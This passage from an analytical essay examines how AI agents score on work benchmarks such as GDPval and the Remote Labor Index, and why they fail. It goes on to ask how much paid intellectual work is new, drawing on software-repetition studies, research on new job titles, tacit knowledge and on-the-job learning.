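| Agents' Last Exam | not reported | 25% (early chart) | 45.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon, late 2026) |
| Labour-market tasks | mostly 20 minutes to 10 hours | about 50% on tasks of 3 to 4 hours (mid-2024) | about 65% (late 2025) |

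The last row describes leading models as a group, and each of the others describes the best single system. The latest GDPval score comes from *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a comparison published by Epoch AI. The latest Remote Labor Index score comes from Scale Labs. The 25% for Agents' Last Exam is less certain because it comes from a Snorkel AI chart that conflicts with the current leaderboard and is apparently older.

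### How familiar the tasks are

None of these studies measured how close its tasks are to a model's training data. GDPval's tasks are probably among the most familiar to models. They require common kinds of documents, and OpenAI has published the prompts and files for the 220 graded tasks, so newer models could have trained on them. OpenAI also pays professionals to create knowledge-work data, which may resemble these tasks. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of the tasks involve looking ahead to a period that has now passed, such as the first half of 2025, so a model with web access can look up what happened.

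The labour-market tasks are also ordinary, and GPT-4 had selected them as suitable for language models. Agents' Last Exam covers more specialised work, but some of it follows textbook methods, such as a standard formula for pricing options. Its organisers release new public tasks about every six months to limit contamination.

Contamination is least likely in the Remote Labor Index, because a web search finds none of its briefs and only ten projects are public. Mazeika and colleagues planned to score models on the other 230, but the published percentages match whole numbers of projects out of 240 (Opus 5.5's 21.25% is 51), so they seem to include the public ones. Even if Opus 5.5 had learned all ten, it would have completed 41 of the other 230, or 18%, so contamination can't explain most of the rise from 2.5%. The work may also be less familiar to models than GDPval's, because the web is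 full of finished drawings and videos but has fewer records of the steps taken in a design program to make them.

### Missing and excess information

GDPval's prompts give a model all the context it needs. To test the effect of this context, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length by removing details such as where to find a figure in the attached files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The work was the same, so unfamiliar content does not explain the drop. People might also have done worse with the shorter prompts, but nobody tested this.

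Extra files can also make a task harder for models. APEX-Agents, another benchmark that Brand and Burnham examined, has 480 tasks for investment bankers, consultants and lawyers. The agent works in a file system that includes duplicates, half-finished projects and documents about other clients. In February 2026 the best score was 30%, compared with 74% on GDPval, even though the APEX tasks take experts only two hours on average. The extra files are one plausible reason for the gap, but the benchmark's creators had also revised the tasks to make them harder for models, and an AI system graded the work.

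In GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, an agent gets one set of instructions and hands in one set of files, so it can't ask the client to clarify an unclear brief as an employee could. The tests therefore leave out part of the difficulty of real work, but also a common way of dealing with it. HiL-Bench, a separate Scale Labs test, measures whether agents notice missing information and ask useful questions. The best model, Muse Wonder 1.0, scored about 80%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 65%.

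### Files that the agent never looked at

Many early failures on the Remote Labor Index had little to do with specialist knowledge. Mazeika and colleagues report that 17.6% of the deliverables had corrupted files and 35.7% were incomplete, including a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. They also report that 45.6% were of poor quality, such as childlike drawings made of simple shapes. Agents often couldn't check work that a person would look at, listen to or play. They did better at writing reports, retrieving data and some audio editing.

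GPT-5's work on GDPval had similar problems. Over half of the PDFs it produced contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues then told it to convert its documents to images and look at them before submitting. It did so in 97% of runs, up from 15%, and the black squares disappeared. The new prompt raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 percentage points, although 64% of its PowerPoint files still had serious formatting errors. Experts rejected GPT-5's work for factual errors in only 2% of all samples, compared with about 10% for failing to follow instructions and about 6% for formatting.

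The Remote Labor Index now gives agents more time and better tools than it did at first. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had an hour per project and little relevant software. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, newer ones have up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticises each draft. Some of the rise in scores therefore comes from the improved setup. The model also matters. In the improved setup, GPT-5.5 completed 6.3% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 15.8%. However, Fable 5 had three times the budget of the others, partly because it costs more per token.

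Visual checking is also difficult for AI judges. One project asked for a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no textures. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on earlier models, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as human judges did.

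### Near misses and acceptable losses

Gemini 4 Carbon passes 45.9% of Agents' Last Exam but scores 77.4% when partial credit counts. If every pass earns full marks, then

average credit on failed tasks = (77.4 − 45.9) / (100 − 45.9) = 58%.

The model therefore did a good part of the work on tasks that count as complete failures, but most of these failures probably involved more than one mistake. If every task had 20 equally weighted requirements and the agent met each one 96% of the time, independently, it would pass 44% of tasks, about the same as Gemini, but its failed attempts would score an average of 93%.

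All-or-nothing grading is reasonable for a circuit board, which may be useless with one wrong connection, but a client could still save time with an analysis three-quarters finished if the missing quarter is easy to spot.

In GDPval, a model can lose to a human professional even if its work is usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review tasks on which GPT-5 had lost. The experts rated about 29% of these losses bad or catastrophic, and in 23% they preferred the model's version. In most of the rest, the model's work was acceptable but weaker than the human's. Professionals agreed with one another on only 71% of comparisons, so one expert's verdict is a noisy measure of quality.

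Even a fast model saves little time if someone has to check everything. GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as the experts, who took an average of 404 minutes per task, but reviewing its work took 109 minutes. Suppose an expert tries the model once and redoes the task whenever the result isn't good enough. With GPT-5's 39% success rate,

expected time = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes,

which is only 12% faster than working without the model.

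### Longer tasks

Because small errors compound, one might expect a model to fail more often on longer tasks. Mertens and colleagues found only a gentle decline. They fitted the equation

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − 0.31 × log₁₀(T),

where p is the chance that a worker rates the answer as good enough, T is the time the task takes a person, and a is a constant. A task ten times as long lowers the left side by 0.31, which takes a success rate of 60% down to 52%. Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks.

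Because the curve is so flat, a model's time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time) depends heavily on the grading standard. For leading models in mid-2024, Mertens and colleagues found a time horizon of about three hours when answers only had to be minimally sufficient, but nine minutes when they had to be of average quality.

On the Remote Labor Index, success did not fall as projects got longer. The Center for AI Safety says human time is a poor guide to difficulty here, because models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. On GDPval, by contrast, models' win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer.

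Task length matters much more in software tests by the research organisation METR. When Mertens and colleagues fitted their equation to METR's earlier data, the slope was more than three times as steep. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on METR's newer tasks. The best agents complete about a fifth of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, where the median project took a person 11.5 hours. They should complete well over half if their ability on METR's newer tasks carried over to freelance work.

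Mertens and colleagues suggest that the slope may depend on how many of a task's steps rely on earlier ones. An early mistake in a long program can break everything after it, while a long report with one weak paragraph may still be acceptable. The subject matter seems less important, since their computing and mathematics tasks had a slope of only −0.25. Those tasks were self-contained text exercises graded by people, whereas METR's are mostly technical problems with definite answers.

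### Different jobs in one company

Success rates also vary widely by task within a single workplace. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without human help. The October estimates were 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

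The public web alone can't easily explain this gap, because OpenAI's training runs and serving code are equally private. OpenAI could have trained its models on either, though, and outsiders can't tell whether it did. The gap may also come from the type of work. An agent monitoring a training run mostly has to notice when something goes wrong. Serving code has more ways to fail, because it has to fit into a large existing system and be both correct and fast.

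Agents at OpenAI also did worse on longer tasks. They completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Since March, these rates had risen by 23 and 22 percentage points, respectively. Mertens and colleagues likewise found that performance improved about equally across task lengths. However, OpenAI's figures are estimates, and its longer tasks may also differ in kind from its shorter ones.

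### Separating unfamiliarity from other causes

The same model can get very different scores on the same work. On MBABench 2.0, a test of building financial models in spreadsheets that Snorkel AI also lists, GPT-6 Astra scored 15.8% in OpenAI's coding harness, Codex, and 7.9% in ChatGPT. The tasks were equally familiar to the model both times, so the difference must come from the harness or its settings.

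How long a model works on a task can also affect its score. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own version of GDPval, rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, this means Astra would lose about 56% of direct comparisons with Sol. Astra averaged 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol. Astra may have scored lower because it stopped too early, which seems more plausible than the newer model being less familiar with office documents.

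These results show that context, checking and effort cause some of the failures. They do not show how many of the remaining failures come from unfamiliar content, because none of the studies varied how familiar the content was while keeping everything else the same. Comparing GDPval with the Remote Labor Index does not answer this either, because the two differ in almost every respect.

A better experiment would apply the method of the base-nine sums to paid work. Suppose the task is to calculate a hotel's payroll. In the familiar version, staff earn one and a half times their normal pay after 40 hours a week. In the unfamiliar version, the higher rate starts after the third consecutive night shift, and a one-page guide explains the rule. Each version could cover 10 employees or 200, with the hours in one table or scattered across emails and scanned forms. Payroll clerks would need to attempt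 all eight combinations, to check that the unfamiliar rule isn't harder to apply.

The table shows three possible outcomes, with invented scores. "Easy conditions" means few employees and a tidy table, and "hard conditions" means many employees and scattered records.

| Main cause of failure | Familiar rule, easy conditions | Familiar rule, hard conditions | Unfamiliar rule, easy conditions | Unfamiliar rule, hard conditions |
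|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and context | 90% | 50% | 85% | 45% |
| Unfamiliar content | 90% | 85% | 50% | 45% |
| The combination | 90% | 80% | 80% | 30% |

The first two models would both score 45% on an ordinary benchmark that tested only the unfamiliar rule in hard conditions, although they fail for different reasons. The first needs better memory and search, while the second needs to be better at learning rules from a guide. Running each task several times would show whether a model can't do the work or does it unreliably, and partial credit would distinguish a wrong rule from one mistyped number.

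The payroll test would cover only unfamiliar written rules. To study an office's undocumented habits, researchers could compare agents with experienced workers who are new to the company and have the same files.

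## How much of paid work is new

A model that struggles with unusual overtime rules could still run most payrolls, because most employers use ordinary ones. The same may be true of intellectual work in general. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Most tasks resemble tasks that people have done before.
2. Records or demonstrations of those tasks exist, or AI companies can buy them.
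3. Models do well on tasks that are close to their training data.
4. So AI can automate most intellectual work without generalising far.

If this is right, Sutskever could be correct that models generalise far worse than people, and that would matter little for most jobs. But "most" could mean most tasks, most hours or most of what customers pay for, and the argument may hold for one of these but not another.

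### How much software repeats earlier software

Software is a good place to look for repetition because so much of it is public. In *On the Naturalness of Software*, Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012) measured how well a simple statistical model could predict each token of a program from the tokens just before it. They used the same measure of surprise as the tests of vintage models, but averaged it per token instead of per byte. An average of 2 bits is what the model would score if it always gave four tokens an equal chance, and 8 bits is what it would score with 256 tokens. English text averaged just under 8 bits. Java programs were far more predictable, in some cases below 2 bits.

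Java's strict grammar explains only part of this. The model always did better on unseen code from the project it had trained on than on code from nine other Java projects, so each project has its own patterns, such as its vocabulary and the order in which it calls functions.

Gabel and Su (2010), in *A Study of the Uniqueness of Source Code*, asked how much of each of 6,000 software projects a programmer could assemble by copying and pasting code from the others. The projects contained 420 million lines of C, C++ and Java. They ignored duplicate files, which would have inflated the result. Lopes and colleagues (2017), in *DéjàVu*, later found that only 85 million of 482 million files on GitHub were distinct.

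Gabel and Su repeated the comparison, ignoring the names that programmers choose. The line `total = price * quantity;` then matches `area = width * height;`, because both have six tokens and differ only in the names. The table shows the median share of a project's code that belonged to a matching passage.

| Length of passage | Java, exact match | Java, ignoring names | C++, exact match | C++, ignoring names |
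|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 tokens (about 1 line) | 69.5% | 98.2% | 54.5% | 97.9% |
| 20 tokens (about 3 lines) | 9.6% | 72.2% | 3.2% | 48.1% |
| 35 tokens (about 5 lines) | 3.9% | 23.0% | 0.9% | 9.8% |
| 77 tokens (about 11 lines) | 1.8% | 4.9% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 120 tokens (about 17 lines) | 1.3% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

If the names in the code are ignored, programmers had already written nearly every line somewhere else, but almost no passage of 17 lines. Neither comparison measures how new the work was. A line that multiplies a price by a quantity has the same form as one that multiplies a width by a height, but it serves a different purpose. And 17 lines that nobody has written before may do something quite ordinary, just as adding two twelve-digit numbers is routine even when nobody has written that sum before.

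According to the figures, programmers mostly recombine familiar lines. This only partly supports the first premise, because much of a programmer's skill is in choosing which lines to combine, and counting matches can't measure how familiar those choices are.

Programmers also spend much of their time changing existing software. *The Plastic Surgery Hypothesis* (Barr, Brun and colleagues, 2014) examined 15,723 changes to large Java projects. On average, 43% of a change consisted of lines already in the version being changed, and 11% of changes consisted entirely of such lines. Other projects supplied only 9% on average, so the best source of material for a change is usually the project itself. A model that has never seen a company's private code may therefore find much of what it needs by reading that code when it starts work.

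### Jobs that did not exist in 1940

Job titles suggest that work changes much more than this. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) compared successive editions of the index the US Census Bureau uses to classify people's descriptions of their jobs. They estimated that about 60% of US workers in 2018, and 74% of professionals, had job titles added to the index after 1940.

The 60% figure is approximate because the Census Bureau does not publish how many people hold each detailed title. Autor and colleagues assumed that workers were spread evenly over the titles within an occupation. If an occupation had 50 titles and ten were new, they counted a fifth of its workers as doing new work, even if nearly everyone still held one of the old titles.

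*What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) used confidential records of what workers wrote on their survey forms, and found that 18.3% of workers between 2011 and 2023 had job titles introduced since 1970. The older method would have put this share at about a third. If that method overstated the share by the same ratio over the longer period, the 60% estimate would fall to about a third. The correction is probably smaller, because the even-spread assumption is least accurate for the newest titles, which few people hold at first. The direct count may also be a little low, since it required a closer match for new titles than for old ones.

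A new job title does not always mean a new activity. "Sommelier" entered the index in 2010, long after people began advising diners on wine, because there were then enough sommeliers for the Census Bureau to list them separately. According to the 2024 study, new work often adds expertise to an existing activity, as when an electrician learns to install solar panels, or reflects growth in a niche such as nail care. Wholly new activities, such as inventing aeroplanes, are rarer. Orville and Wilbur Wright described themselves as bicycle merchants in the 1900 census and as aeroplane inventors in the 1910 census.

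One way to test whether new job titles require new skills is to compare wages, since employers would have little reason to pay more for a title that was only a new label. Autor and colleagues compared workers in the same detailed occupation, with similar education and other characteristics, and found that those with new titles earned about 2.5% more. The difference fell to 1.8% when they also compared people in the same industry and county. In that stricter comparison, the difference was 3.8% for titles linked to new technology and 1.0% for the rest.

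More capable people may be more likely to take new kinds of job, so these jobs could pay more without requiring any new skill. According to MIT's summary of the research, people who did new work in 1940 were unusually likely to be doing new work in 1950, including different new work. MIT takes this as a sign that they had gained valuable skills, but it would also happen if some people were more adaptable. Wages also reflect how scarce a skill is, and an old skill can be scarce. The evidence suggests that many new job titles involve some new expertise, but the small wage premium suggests that most of the work is similar to what other people in the same occupation do.

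The 60% figure counts work as new if it appeared after 1940, but for a language model the important date is the end of its training data. A sommelier's work is new by the 1940 standard, yet many books have been written about it. If 18.3% of workers have titles that appeared between 1970 and 2018, the average is about 0.4% of the workforce per year, so even a model with training data two years out of date would have missed very few new occupations. This is only a rough guide, since new titles don't gain workers at a steady rate and jobs can change while keeping the same title, as a tax adviser's does when tax law changes.

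The extra pay for new work also seems to fade. After adjusting for workers' characteristics, Autor and colleagues found a premium of 4.7% for job titles introduced since 2000, 1.6% for those from 1980 to 2000, and none for those from the 1970s. NBER's *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* attributes such a decline to expertise spreading through the workforce, although the newest jobs may just be inherently better paid. As expertise spreads, people usually write manuals and teach courses, which can become training data. So AI may be able to take over a new kind of work at about the time that work stops being unusual.

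### Knowledge that nobody has written down

The second premise is that records of familiar work exist or are for sale. Much skilled work depends on tacit knowledge, which people have but can't fully explain. An experienced lawyer may sense that the other side is ready to settle without being able to say why she thinks so. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Tacit knowledge was a barrier to automation as long as programmers had to specify each step.

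Autor and Thompson argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that modern AI has largely removed the barrier because it learns from examples. Nobody can write down exact rules for recognising a friend in a baby photograph, but a network can learn to match faces from enough pictures. Research from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas seems to contradict this. According to a summary by Neilen (2026), it found that AI replaces codified knowledge, the kind in textbooks and documentation, but makes tacit knowledge more useful.

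The two views are compatible if what matters is whether the examples contain the information the skill depends on. A photograph contains everything a person uses to recognise a face. The lawyer's emails may show that she waited two days before making an offer, but not the pause on the telephone that persuaded her to wait. A model trained on the emails would be given the decision without the reason for it. More recordings of calls and meetings would help, so tacit knowledge is an obstacle mainly where nobody has recorded what the expert was responding to.

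Facts known only inside a company are a simpler problem. A new employee who doesn't know which customers get a discount looks it up or asks. An agent can do the same through in-context learning if the company has written the rule down and gives the agent access. Barr and colleagues' results suggest how useful that access could be in software. Access helps less when only a colleague remembers the rule.

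Where no suitable records exist, AI companies can pay to have them made. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments for reinforcement learning. Some environments teach a model to use a web browser, others to build financial models in Excel. Kourabi and Dylan Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, report that major gains in ability were coming from using more computing power for this kind of training.

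Whether a company will pay to train a model on a task depends on how many people do that task. Suppose it costs $500,000 to hire experts, build an environment and check the results. That is 50 cents per worker if a million people do the task, but $10,000 per worker if only 50 do, and the environment may be out of date within a year. There could be a great many of these rare tasks, each done by too few people to justify the cost. Training directly on common tasks can replace generalisation, but on rare ones a model has to rely on what it learned from other training.

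Some experience cannot be bought. A company may merge with a rival only once, and its managers may wait years to learn whether the decision was wise. Nobody can assemble thousands of comparable mergers with known results, and a simulated merger is only as accurate as its assumptions. People also make such decisions with little practice, so the scarcity of examples limits automation only if people generalise better than models from related experience.

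The supply of experts may also shrink. Neilen points out that new employees mainly contribute codified knowledge, which is the part AI can replace. If firms hire fewer of them, fewer people will gain the experience that makes someone worth learning from. Autor and Thompson expect apprenticeships, simulators and similar arrangements to provide that experience, as medical residencies already do for doctors.

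### Rare cases and long chains

A model that does well on familiar tasks may still fail at the ones that matter most. Suppose an insurance office handles 95 routine claims worth $100 each to the firm and five complicated ones worth $5,000 each, for totals of $9,500 and $25,000. A model that handles all the routine claims and none of the complicated ones does 95% of the tasks but provides only 28% of the value.

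The office could still let the model handle the routine claims and give the rest to people. This works if the model can tell which claims are routine, but fraudulent invoices, for example, are made to look ordinary. A model that approved every invoice would be right almost all the time and still miss the only ones the checks were meant to catch.

Long tasks create another difficulty. Suppose a report takes 20 steps, a mistake in any step spoils it, and a model gets each step right 98% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of a good report is

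0.98²⁰ = 67%.

If one step is unfamiliar and the model gets it right only half the time, the chance of getting all 20 steps right falls to 0.98¹⁹ × 0.5, or 34%, even though 95% of the steps are familiar. The table also shows the result when someone checks the familiar steps and corrects nine out of ten mistakes.

| Steps in the report | Chance of a good report, without checks | With checks on the familiar steps |
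|---|---|---|
| 20 familiar steps | 67% | 96% |
| 19 familiar steps, and an unfamiliar one that the model attempts | 34% | 48% |
| 19 familiar steps, and an unfamiliar one that a person gets right | 68% | 96% |

Checking solves most of the problem when every step is familiar, because familiar mistakes are easier to recognise. It can't make up for the unfamiliar step, which a person has to do. The figures are too pessimistic for work where a mistake in one step doesn't ruin the rest.

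Jobs also combine tasks that customers want from the same person. According to a column in Asia Times, Garicano and colleagues theorise in a 2026 study that radiologists still have jobs, even though AI can do most of the basic reading of scans, because patients need the other work radiologists do. They expect employment in such jobs to hold up until AI is extremely good. This may partly explain why, as Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* observes, models could match experts on GDPval's sample of office tasks while having little effect on the economy.

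### Familiar work can be expert work

A task that is hard for people can be familiar to a model, so AI will not necessarily take the easy tasks and leave people the difficult ones. Diagnosing a disease from symptoms and test results takes years of training, but medical journals contain a huge number of worked cases. There may be few good records of how to greet an anxious patient, even though doing so takes no medical training.

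Autor and Thompson compare two occupations over about 40 years to show why it matters to workers which tasks are automated. Software took over filing and basic arithmetic from accounting clerks, which left them with the more expert work of reconciling accounts and solving problems. Fewer people could do the job, and employment fell by 32% while wages rose by 39%. For inventory clerks, scanners and software took over the expert work of tracking and pricing, which left them mostly counting and stocking shelves. More people could do that, so employment rose by 175% and wages fell by 13%.

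Autor and Thompson found a similar pattern across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018, which is stronger evidence than two occupations alone. They measured expertise by how specialised the vocabulary was in task descriptions. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18%. The measure is indirect, since some demanding tasks can be described in plain words. The data also predates language models, which can learn expert tasks that earlier software could not.

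Autor and Thompson also reject what they call the "lump of expertise fallacy", the belief that there is a fixed amount of expertise to master. They expect AI to create needs that nobody can yet imagine, as flight created a need for aircraft crews. If so, a growing share of the work left to people would be new as AI took over familiar tasks. A model that could do 90% of today's work might do much less of the work that people are paid for in 2040, unless developers kept training it on new tasks or it could learn them itself. Autor and Thompson do not rule out that machines will eventually do everything better and more cheaply than people, in which case new expertise would not protect anyone's wages.

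### How often people do something new

In forum debates about AI, some people argue that humans rarely leave their own training distribution. On this view, a person forms a truly new concept perhaps a few times in a lifetime and otherwise applies methods learned from others. Science advances in small steps that widen what researchers know. If a hard problem needs five ideas, almost nobody can solve it while only two of them exist. Once four exist, several groups may solve it at almost the same time, because only one idea is missing.

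This is a good reply to anyone who compares language models with Einstein rather than with an ordinary office worker. But it doesn't show that ordinary work needs no generalisation, because people may make small adjustments without noticing. Another participant guessed that a language model living a normal human life would do something strangely stupid within an hour or two, and that its mistakes would accumulate if nobody corrected them. A benchmark of self-contained tasks wouldn't reveal this weakness, if it exists, because each task ends before the consequences of a mistake appear.

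A related claim is that solving 99% of problems would make work almost 100 times as fast, with people dealing with the few new ones. That would be true if every problem took the same time. If the newest 1% of problems took up 20% of people's time, automating everything else completely would make the work only five times as fast:

greatest speed-up = 1 / share of time still spent by people = 1 / 0.2 = 5.

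Others think that people will have to do each new kind of work before models can do it. They imagine an economy in which much human work consists of producing training data for niche or new tasks. People would solve each problem once, and AI would then reuse the solution almost for free. Such an economy could be highly automated even if models generalised poorly.

The recent mathematical proofs are evidence against a strict version of this claim, because no person had already solved those problems. But where results are harder to check than in mathematics, people may still have to solve new problems before models can, partly because someone has to find out what counts as a good answer.

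The original argument is therefore strongest for common digital tasks that leave good records and have easily checked results. Much intellectual work fits that description, probably including much of what people consider highly skilled. The argument is weaker for whole jobs, and weaker still when work is measured by its value, because a few unfamiliar steps can determine whether the rest is worth anything.

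### Learning on the job

Employers expect a new employee to learn the company's habits, make mistakes and improve. If a model could learn on the job in this way, it would matter much less which tasks its developers had included in training.

Today's models mostly can't keep learning after training, because their weights stay fixed. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares updating a model to having to relearn driving just to learn parallel parking. Developers have to retrain it on the old material as well as the new, which is slow and expensive. Agents can keep notes, as Opus 4.6 kept its Brainfuck tools, but Opus had to start again in each new session.

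Patel thinks learning on the job is the most important ability that models lack. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he writes that AI companies are instead betting that training on millions of checkable tasks, in thousands of environments, will produce a general ability to make progress on long and ambiguous problems. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that if models will soon learn on the job, there is no point in building in skills such as using Excel.

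The dilemma is weaker than it seems. Even if models could learn on the job, it would be wasteful for a million copies to learn Excel separately when a developer could teach it once. Training on many tasks might also teach a model how to learn new ones. Li and Webb's small networks learned to apply a general rule when their training data was varied enough, and GPT-6 Astra could work out the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people. But those games gave quick, clear feedback, while an employee may wait months to find out that a client was unhappy.

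Some forum participants doubt that the inability to learn on the job was the main obstacle for the agents of the time, which often failed at tasks of a few hours through plain mistakes. People also learn little in their first few hours in a job, so better reasoning could help more at that stage. This objection weakens as agents improve, because once a model can reliably do a day's work, an employer will want to know whether it will get better at the job over the following months.

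Training a model to take better notes could improve its work on the hundredth day of a job without changing its weights during the job. *Prosaic Continual Learning* suggests having a model write notes during one task and rewarding it for how well it does on later tasks with those notes. Some later tasks would be similar to the first and others different, so that the model also learned when to ignore its notes. A penalty for length would keep the notes short enough to fit in the prompt. The proposal had not been tested, and the notes might become too dense for people to read.

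Notes should work well for facts and explicit rules, such as a client's dislike of long reports or the overtime rate after a third night shift. They are less suited to skills that improve with practice. A person who has read a page of advice on negotiating may still need many negotiations to become good at it. Similarly, written advice alone hardly helped the weaker agents with Brainfuck.
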